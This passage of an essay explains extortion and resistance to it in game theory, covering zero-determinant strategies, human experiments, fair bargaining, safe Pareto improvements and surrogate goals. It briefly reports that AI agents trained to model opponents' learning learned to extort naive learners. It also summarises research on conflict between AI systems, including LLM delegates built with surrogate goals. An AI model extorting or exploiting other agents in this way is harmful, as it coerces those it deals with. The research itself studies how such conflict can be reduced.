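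The victim can't get more than 21/11 with any plan. Let *a* be the long-run share of rounds in which both cooperate, *b* the share in which only the extorter does, and *d* the share in which only the victim does. The enforced ratio implies that 7*d* = 4*a* + 13*b*, so the victim's surplus is (10*a* + 15*b*)/7. Since *a* + *b* + *d* can't exceed 1, 11*a* + 20*b* can't exceed 7. The surplus is therefore at most 10/11, which the victim gets by always cooperating.

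An extorter can demand a higher ratio, but the victim then has less incentive to cooperate. With a ratio of 5, the extorter averages 3.94 and the victim 1.59 if the victim always cooperates. As the ratio grows without limit, these averages approach 4.33 and 1, and the victim gains almost nothing by cooperating.

Press and Dyson simulated an extorter with a ratio of 5 against a victim that made small changes to its strategy whenever they raised its own payoff. In all ten runs shown, the victim ended up giving the extorter the full payoff of 3.94. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) trained AI agents that took account of how their opponents learn. Against naive learners, these agents learned to extort, using strategies that closely resembled Press and Dyson's.

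### A dominated action in an undominated plan

Cooperating is strictly dominated in a single round, yet the extorter cooperates in 64% of its rounds with a fully cooperative victim. In each of those rounds it accepts 3 when it could have had 5, because its cooperation rewards the victim for giving in. In a one-off threat, by contrast, the dominated action is the punishment. If the extorter has just cooperated, the victim's cooperation in that round raises the chance that the extorter cooperates in the next from 1/2 to 11/13. If the extorter has just defected, the chance rises from 0 to 7/26. If the extorter always defected, a cooperative victim would get 0 and would do better by defecting too.

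The extortion plan as a whole isn't strictly dominated, because no other plan does better against an agent that always defects. Against such an agent, no plan can earn more than 1 in any round, so none can average more than 1. The extortion plan achieves this average because the extorter never cooperates again once it has defected against a constant defector. If it starts by cooperating, it cooperates in only two rounds on average, which doesn't affect its long-run average payoff.

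Even the plan of always cooperating isn't strictly dominated. Suppose the other agent cooperates until its partner first defects, then defects forever. Always cooperating then averages 3 per round, and no other plan can average more, because the first defection earns 5 in that round and at most 1 in each later round.

Dominance in a single round doesn't determine which long-run plan is best, because the other agent's later actions may depend on what the first agent does now. An agent that avoided strictly dominated actions in every round would always defect. It couldn't extort anybody, but it also couldn't sustain mutual cooperation with an agent that rewards cooperation.

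If the final round is known, the rule against strictly dominated actions applies in that round, because the agent's action cannot affect any later action. The extortion plan is then weakly dominated by an otherwise identical plan that always defects in the final round.

### Extorters in evolving populations

An extorter does badly against another extorter. If each enforces a surplus three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, so each gets 1. In a population where successful plans spread, extorters meet one another more often as they become common.

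Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, compared zero-determinant plans with *win-stay, lose-shift*, in which an agent repeats its last action after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. With the extortion plan used here, the long-run averages of the agent on the left are:

| | Against an extorter | Against win-stay, lose-shift | Against a constant defector |
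|---|---|---|---|
| Extorter | 1 | 2.36 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.45 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Constant defector | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The extorter beats win-stay, lose-shift in a direct match, by 2.36 to 1.45. But in a population with only these two plans, win-stay, lose-shift earns more than extortion against either one, so extortion is strictly dominated and dies out under the replicator dynamic. Extortion is no longer strictly dominated when the game also includes constant defectors.

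Adami and Hintze's main example was a plan that holds every opponent to an average payoff of 2. It too outscored win-stay, lose-shift in direct matches but lost to it under evolution, both in the replicator equations and in simulations with 1,024 agents. When mutation could also change the plans, populations that started with this plan evolved into cooperators of a different kind.

Extorters would do better if they could recognise one another and cooperate among themselves. Adami and Hintze calculate that agents who do this, and hold everyone else to a payoff of 2, would drive out constant defectors if they started as more than 20% of the population. But others could copy the mark they recognise one another by, so Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived.

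Extortion can still help cooperation get started. Among constant defectors, an extorter earns 1, the same as everybody else, so extorters can become common by luck. An agent using win-stay, lose-shift earns only 0.5 among defectors, but it has the advantage once extorters have replaced most of them. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found this pattern in simulations with a related payoff matrix, and described extorters as catalysts for cooperation.

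They also identify two situations in which extortion itself succeeds. One is a very small population, of about ten members or fewer in their simulations, where outscoring one's partner matters more than earning a high payoff. The other is a game between two separate populations, such as host animals and the microbes living in them, where extorters in the same population never meet each other. If the microbes evolve faster, they adapt to the hosts by cooperating, and the hosts end up with more than 90% of the surplus on average. If both evolve at the same speed, neither extorts the other. A host population that adapted quickly would switch from extortion to constant defection, which earns a higher payoff against cooperative microbes, and the microbes would then stop cooperating.

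In larger populations, evolution favours *generous* zero-determinant plans, which Stewart and Plotkin (2013) study in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A generous agent measures payoffs against the 3 from mutual cooperation instead of the 1 from mutual defection. For instance, it may ensure that its payoff falls short of 3 by three times as much as the other agent's. It never outscores the other agent in the long run, but two such agents get 3 each.

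In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations of 100 agents restricted to zero-determinant plans, populations that began with extortion moved towards generosity. When the agents could use any plan that depends only on the last round, all but very small populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous plans as chance would predict. These results don't make generosity the best choice against every mix of opponents. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 plans through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

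### Extorting people

The theory predicts that a person who faces an extorter and wants as much money as possible will learn to cooperate fully. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 biology students play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, the payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. These match the payoffs used here, at 10 cents a point.

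Sixteen students faced the plan with probabilities 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0, which enforces a ratio of 3. The others faced a milder extorter or one of two generous programs. Both extorters outscored their human partners, but earned less than the generous programs did:

| Program | Program's average per round |
|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 23.5 cents |
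| Strong generosity | 23.7 cents |

The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extorters and 67.7% against the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program.

Refusing to cooperate cost the students money. Those who faced strong extortion earned about 13 cents a round, but would have earned about 19 in the long run by always cooperating. On average, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9. Confusion might explain some of the refusals, since a strategy that uses chance is hard to work out. But the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

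In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, using only the strong extorter and the strong generous program. They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether the students knew that they were playing against a computer. Extortion did better than generosity only in the 500-round game in which students knew this, averaging 2.94 points a round compared with 2.26. Over the last 60 rounds the extorter averaged 3.13, more than it would have scored under mutual cooperation. These students cooperated about equally with both programs, in 68% and 65% of rounds.

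When students knew they were playing a computer, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds. When students didn't know what they were playing against, the generous program earned more in both the short and the long game. So the students needed time to learn, but time wasn't enough if they didn't know their opponent was a computer. Those who knew may have cared less about fairness from a machine, or seen no point in trying to change its behaviour. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it didn't include a human opponent known to follow a fixed plan.

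When people play against people, extortion seems to need some further advantage. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had pairs of students play 49 rounds. Without a bonus, students cooperated in 55% of rounds, and none appeared to use extortion. In other pairs, one or both students could win an extra €10 by finishing at least 10% ahead of their partner. Cooperation fell to 35%, and some students behaved like extorters. Their partners often defected in return, but the extorters didn't become more cooperative. The extorters earned less from the game itself than generous players did in the pairs without a bonus, so extortion paid only because of the €10.

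Unequal power can have a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 players in the stronger position behaved as extorters in a treatment where partners could be replaced. The extorters averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while the other 16 stronger players averaged 22.1. Extortion may not have caused the whole gap between the two groups of stronger players, because they chose for themselves how to behave.

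*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) compares different repeated games. People tried to extort one another, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

### Victims that don't adapt

An extorter profits because it keeps to its plan while the victim adjusts. A victim can try to reverse these roles by keeping to a plan of its own. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies "unbending" plans, against which an extorter maximizing its own payoff will eventually offer an equal split.

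The strong generous program from the experiments, for example, cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 2/11 after being exploited, 1 after exploiting its opponent and 4/11 after mutual defection. Its average payoff always falls short of 3 by three times as much as its opponent's does. If the opponent is an extorter that enforces a ratio of *χ*, the two payoff relations together give the extorter an average of (7*χ* − 1)/(3*χ* − 1).

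| Ratio the extorter enforces | Extorter's average if the victim always cooperates | Extorter's average against the generous plan | Generous victim's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.71 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

An extorter earns more by demanding more from a victim that gives in, but earns less by doing so against the generous plan. If it adjusts its ratio to raise its own payoff against that plan, it will lower the ratio to 1, at which point both agents get 3. Switching to always defecting would earn it an average of only 2.23. The victim doesn't have to announce anything, because the extorter can discover all this from its own payoffs.

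Agents can use similar plans in larger groups. *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games* (Li and Hao, 2019) considers *n* agents who each decide in every round whether to put one unit into a pot. The pot grows by a factor of *r* and everyone shares it equally. Since *r* is less than *n*, keeping the unit is strictly dominant in a single round. But if *r* is more than *n*/2, one agent can adopt a plan that caps each other agent's average payoff at what that agent would get if everyone always contributed. The other agents can reach this cap only if everyone always contributes.

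Unbending plans work only if the extorter adapts. If the extorter keeps its ratio at 3 and the victim keeps to the generous plan, the extorter averages 2.5 a round and the victim 1.5, about 0.41 less than the 1.91 the victim would get by always cooperating. Press and Dyson describe an extorter that has set its plan and "gone to lunch", so that resisting it achieves nothing. The victim therefore has to judge whether the extorter will ever respond to its own losses.

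## Refusing extortion at a cost to oneself

Resisting extortion in a repeated game may teach the extorter to stop, because it learns from its losses, but in a single encounter resistance helps only if the extorter expects it before making the threat. In the threat game, the extorter demands 2, and punishing a refusal lowers the victim's payoff by 5 and the extorter's by 1. An extorter that is certain the victim will refuse would lose 1 by threatening and punishing, so it leaves the victim alone.

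A victim that refuses an extorter committed to punishing it loses 5 instead of the 2 it would lose by giving in. Refusing is therefore the worse action for the victim at that moment, just as punishing is for the extorter. Each agent's plan is useful only if the other agent knows of it and adapts to it.

### Refusing some of the time

To make a threat of certain punishment unprofitable on average, the victim only needs to refuse slightly more than two-thirds of the time. If it is threatened anyway, this policy loses it about 4 on average, compared with 5 if it always refuses.

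In general, if the extorter demands *D*, punishes every refusal, and loses *K* each time it punishes, the victim has to refuse with probability *D*/(*D* + *K*) to remove the profit. The victim has to refuse more often when the demand is larger or the extorter loses less by punishing. If the extorter loses nothing by punishing, the victim has to refuse every time. If the extorter punishes only 40% of refusals, the victim has to refuse five times in six. But in that case the victim loses 2 on average whether it refuses or pays, so refusing more often doesn't make it worse off.

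Whether resistance is worthwhile depends on how many extorters adapt to it. Suppose that extorters know the victim's plan. A share *x* of them threaten the victim regardless, and the rest do so only if they expect to gain. A victim that always pays loses 2 in every encounter. One that always refuses loses 5*x* on average, which is better than paying if *x* is below 40%. One that refuses just over two thirds of the time loses about 4*x* on average, which is better if *x* is below 50%.

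A practical drawback of refusing at random is that a single payment doesn't reveal how likely the victim was to refuse. If extorters slightly underestimate that probability, they will all expect to gain from threats and will make them. A victim that expects such errors should refuse more than two-thirds of the time.

### Dividing 100 dollars

The same method works for unfair offers. A proposer offers a responder part of $100. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. A responder that always takes the better action after seeing the offer would accept $1, so a proposer that knew this would offer only $1.

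Suppose instead that the responder considers $50 fair. It could reject every lower offer, but it would then get nothing from a proposer with a different idea of fairness. It does better by accepting low offers just often enough that the proposer can't gain by making them. If the proposer offers *x* and keeps 100 − *x*, the right probability of acceptance is 50/(100 − *x*):

| Offer | Probability of rejection | Proposer's expected payoff | Responder's expected payoff |
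|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0 | $50 | $50 |
| $40 | 1/6 | $50 | $33.30 |
| $30 | 2/7 | $50 | $21.40 |
| $10 | 4/9 | $50 | $5.60 |

If the responder rejects low offers slightly more often than this, the proposer's best offer is $50. If the proposer honestly considers $40 fair and offers it, the two still agree about five times in six.

A responder can use this method to enforce any standard of fairness, including a greedy one. If it considered $90 its fair share, it could limit the proposer to $10 on average, and would then reject an even split 80% of the time.

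Once the proposer has offered $40, rejecting the offer costs the responder $40 and the proposer $60. Rejection is therefore dominated for both agents at that point, just as the extorter's punishment is after a refusal. An agent that applied the weaker rule to each situation could never carry out the extorter's threat, but it would also have to accept an offer of $1. The rule excludes both punishing and rejecting because it depends only on the payoffs that are still possible, not on why the agent made its plan.

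Refusing extortion is a less clear case. If the extorter can't revise its plan, switching from refusing to paying raises the extorter's payoff from −1 to 2 and the victim's from −5 to −2, so the rule forbids refusing. If the extorter can still decide not to punish, the rule permits refusing, because the victim might lose 2 by paying when the extorter wouldn't have punished a refusal.

### When agents disagree about what is fair

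An agent can also accept a bargain that is worse for both sides than the one it considers fair, instead of rejecting unfair bargains at random. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. His example is four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. An agent that considers 12 each fair should reject a bargain that gives it 9 and the other agent 14. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other agent, because the other agent gets less than 12 and so gains nothing by insisting on a different standard of fairness.

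In a reply, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each agent should name a fair outcome and receive what the *other* agent's proposal gives it. If two agents dividing $100 each name $60 for themselves and $40 for the other, each gets $40 and $20 is wasted. Each agent's proposal affects only the other's payoff, so neither can gain by naming a different outcome. But as another commenter objected, this also means that neither has any reason to be generous. Even a slightly spiteful agent would offer nothing.

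Some definitions of a fair division reward threats. The *CoCo value* (short for cooperative–competitive) starts from the highest total the agents can reach together, then adjusts the shares according to who would come out ahead if each tried to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. With those aims in the threat game, the victim would refuse and the extorter would punish, leaving the extorter 4 ahead. The highest total is 0, so if payoffs are in money, the CoCo value gives the extorter 2 and the victim −2, which is exactly what the extorter demanded.

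*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, suggests dividing the gains over a fallback in which each agent's action is a best response to the other's. With this fallback, the extorter in the threat game doesn't punish and the victim keeps its money. One weakness is that many games have several such fallbacks. Another, raised by a commenter, is that an agent might really choose to carry out a hostile plan if negotiations fail.

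### Bargaining with acceptable outcomes

In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) turns Yudkowsky's idea into a general procedure. An outcome is a list of mixed strategies, one per agent. Each agent accepts the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The agents discard every outcome that any of them rejects, then pick one that is Pareto optimal among the rest.

An agent's acceptable set must meet three conditions. The agent must have at least one acceptable reply to whatever the others do. If two replies to the same choices by the others are acceptable, every mixture of them must be too. And if a sequence of acceptable outcomes approaches a limit, the limit must also be acceptable.

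Garrabrant proves that the agents can then always find an outcome that they all accept:

1. For any list of strategies, consider each agent's acceptable replies to what the others do.
2. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, at least one list consists entirely of acceptable replies to itself. These lists are exactly the outcomes that everyone accepts, and they form a closed and bounded set.
3. Among these outcomes, keep those that are best for the first agent, then those of them that are best for the second, and so on. Payoffs vary continuously, so each step leaves at least one outcome. Any outcome left at the end is Pareto optimal among those that everyone accepts.

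If the agents accept only best responses, the outcomes they all accept are the Nash equilibria, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma they both defect. Other acceptable sets lead to cooperation. Garrabrant uses a version of the game in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If the agents cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*, their payoffs are 2*q* − *p* and 2*p* − *q*.

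Suppose each agent rejects any outcome in which the other gets more than it does. The first then requires *p* ≤ *q* and the second requires *q* ≤ *p*, so they must cooperate equally often. Under this constraint, they do best when both cooperate with certainty and get 1 each, even though cooperating is strictly dominated.

Now suppose each agent thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit it falls short of 1.1, it requires the other to fall 0.1 short of 0.8. The best outcome both agents accept then gives each 0.69/0.9, or about 0.77. That is less than the 1 each would get from full cooperation, and even less than the 0.8 either could get by giving in.

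Cooperation can also collapse completely. Suppose each agent insists on cooperating one percentage point less often than the other. No positive probabilities satisfy both agents, so both defect and get 0. Each agent lowers its limit by a full point for every point the other's cooperation drops, so the two limits never meet. In the previous example, an agent lowers its limit by only about 0.57 points for each such drop, so the limits meet well above zero. Tolerating a small shortfall would avoid the collapse, but it would also reward partners for cooperating slightly less.

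The procedure has a different problem with a partner that cooperates unconditionally. If the first agent accepts any outcome with *p* ≤ *q*, it can cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each agent 1, while defecting gives the first agent 2 and its partner −1. Both outcomes and all mixtures between them are Pareto optimal, so the procedure doesn't select one. An agent that always matches its partner's probability would cooperate and get 1 less than by defecting, although its partner would have cooperated anyway.

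Later work studies how programs could settle on such an outcome by consulting a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. It avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. Several sets of answers may be consistent, and a *cooperative oracle* gives one that leads to a Pareto optimal outcome among the outcomes the agents' own rules allow.

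Pareto optimality needs a narrower definition here. If it counted a jailer who wants the prisoners to serve as long as possible, every outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma would be Pareto optimal, because any change that helped the prisoners would hurt the jailer. The later work therefore excludes spectators and counts only the agents on whom a given agent's strategy or payoff depends. With this definition, a single oracle can select a Pareto optimal outcome in every self-contained game with finitely many agents. But this result doesn't determine which outcomes an agent should accept, and the right response to a partner that always cooperates is still an open question.

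### Who adapts to whom?

Those who favour firm refusal argue that a well-designed agent isn't worth threatening. If others can predict that it will refuse, they gain nothing by threatening it, so it rarely suffers the harm that refusing can bring. On this view, the agent should refuse even an extorter that can no longer change its plan, because giving in would reward extorters for committing to their threats in advance.

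DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, objects that an extorter can reason in the same way. It too can ignore the other agent's plan and expect the other agent to adapt. Suppose each agent in the threat game either adapts to the other's plan or fixes its own plan without considering the other's. The extorter's payoff comes first:

| | Target adapts | Target always refuses |
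|---|---|---|
| Extorter adapts | 0, 0 or 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Extorter always threatens and punishes | 2, −2 | −1, −5 |

When the extorter and the target both adapt to each other, it isn't clear which of them will give in. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, even if they could simulate each other perfectly, it would be no more obvious that the target would refuse and the extorter back off than that the extorter would stand firm and the target pay.

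Whichever way that case turns out, one side has a reason to stop adapting. If it ends in payment, the target does better by always refusing, as long as fewer than 40% of extorters are inflexible. If it ends without a threat, the extorter does better by always threatening, as long as fewer than two thirds of targets are inflexible. The extorter's threshold is higher because it loses only 1 in a clash.

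Updateless agents, which keep to the plan that looked best at the outset, also face this problem. DiGiovanni argues that they are in effect playing a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each may sensibly refuse to swerve if it expects the other to, and the two may expect different outcomes. Even if both use the same decision theory, they may model the situation differently and make incompatible demands.

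DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be normal, since more agents will accept fair ones, and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. He objects to treating this as guaranteed. Targets may also have an advantage if many of them refuse together, since each refusal makes threats less attractive to extorters, but this again requires extorters to adapt.

### Safe Pareto improvements

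Agents that can't agree on who should give in may still be able to make a clash less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies people who let delegates play a game for them. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves each person at least as well off as before, however the delegates would have played, so nobody has to predict which equilibrium the delegates would have reached.

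In the main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand it or yield, and can come armed or unarmed:

| | Demand, armed | Yield, armed | Demand, unarmed | Yield, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Yield, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Yield, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

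Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never take strictly dominated actions, and removing such actions from the game doesn't change how they play. Second, if two games without dominated actions differ only in the names of the actions and the scales of the payoffs, the delegates play them in the same way. The improvement then works as follows:

1. Both armed actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones, so by default the delegates come armed. They may go to war, which gives each country −3.
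2. The countries instead tell their delegates to come unarmed, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each, although it is really worth 1.
3. The delegates now face the same payoffs as in the armed game, so by the second assumption they demand or yield exactly as they would have done there.
4. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome gives the countries the same payoffs as before.

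For instance, if each delegate demands the desert with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, both demand it one time in sixteen. The new instructions then raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. Even without knowing these probabilities, the countries can see that the new instructions won't make them worse off.

The delegates avoid actions that are dominated in the game they are told to play, but their instructions commit the countries to actions that are strictly dominated in the original game. A country could gain by arming if its rival came unarmed, so each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones.

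The first assumption fails if the delegates can make their own commitments or play the game repeatedly, because dominated actions can then be useful. The second fails if the delegates pay attention to the names or context of the actions, for example because one option stands out.

### Surrogate goals

A target of extortion can also use this idea on its own, by giving its delegate a *surrogate goal*. The delegate then cares as much about preventing something harmless as about preventing the real punishment. In the threat game, the delegate might treat the extorter burning 1 of its own money as if it cost the target 5. The extorter can then threaten to burn money instead of harming the target.

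If the delegate refuses both kinds of threat two-thirds of the time, the extorter gains nothing on average from either. But the target's expected loss falls from 4 under a real threat to 2/3 under a harmless one, because refusing the harmless threat doesn't hurt the target. The target still pays one-third of the time, so a surrogate goal makes failed threats less harmful without preventing extortion. The delegate can give the extorter a reason to switch to the harmless threat by giving in to real threats slightly less often.

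In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build such delegates from language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both the same way. Fine-tuning the model worked about as well as a three-step method, in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. Both worked much better than telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, because it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged when the model detects no surrogate threat.

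Once a surrogate goal has made refusals harmless to the target, the target would like its delegate to refuse more often. An extorter that expected this would do better to keep threatening real harm. The research agenda on safe Pareto improvements (2026) from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, therefore considers a condition called *participation independence*. An agent meets this condition if it makes the same demands it would have made had the other side refused to take part. Proving this to the other side may be hard, because it concerns what the agent would have done in a situation that didn't occur.

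### Token games and payments

Agents can also make safe Pareto improvements without delegates. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) uses *token games*, in which the agents first promise which real actions they will take after each result, then announce moves that have no effect in themselves. Anyone can check afterwards whether the agents kept their promise, while it may be impossible to check what a delegate cares about.

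Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the agents pay each other as well. In this version of Chicken, Column has an extra action, conceding, which swerving strictly dominates:

| | Column dares | Column swerves | Column concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Row swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Column would never concede by default, but conceding gives the highest total payoff. The agents can use it to build a better token game:

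| | Column announces "dare" | Column announces "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Row announces "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Row announces "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For example, if Row announces "dare" and Column announces "swerve", Column really concedes and Row pays it 3. If both announce "dare", they draw lots so that both really dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. Each payoff in the token game is halfway between the original payoff and 5, so the agents should play it as they would have played the original. Both are better off in every case, except that an agent that would have got 5 still gets 5.

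With payments, agents can always find a safe Pareto improvement if none of the outcomes left after repeated elimination has the highest total payoff. They can sometimes find one even if elimination removes nothing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested different methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the improvements were larger. Also eliminating actions that only a mixed strategy dominates raised the share of games with an improvement by 11% to 53% across methods.

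If payments between the agents aren't enough, an outsider can help. Without the option of conceding, the payoffs in this game total −18 if both agents dare and 6 otherwise. The agents can sell the outsider the right to receive 24 if both announce "dare", and promise that in that case they will actually play an outcome with a total payoff of 6. Each then still ends up with −9 from the game, so neither has a reason to play differently, and they divide the price of the right. If each dares with probability 1/6, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The buyer is making an ordinary bet and may lose money.

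### Which improvement, and compared with what?

Many games have several safe Pareto improvements, and the agents may disagree about which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because they let the agents divide the gains in more ways.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) approaches the problem through *renegotiation*. Each agent submits a program that makes its usual demands. If the demands clash and the other program also renegotiates, both programs propose less harmful outcomes and accept one they both agree on. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, each agent prefers to take part under certain assumptions about its beliefs, and no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. One assumption is roughly that an agent doesn't expect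 those who refuse to renegotiate to bargain harder against it because it is willing to. The Center is still studying whether this assumption is reasonable, and what happens when one agent commits before the other.

Safe Pareto improvements make every agent better off than it would have been under its default plan, but, as Oesterheld has also pointed out, this doesn't show that an agent should prefer them to every other plan. For example, an agent that can bind its delegate to a surrogate goal might instead be able to bind it never to pay.
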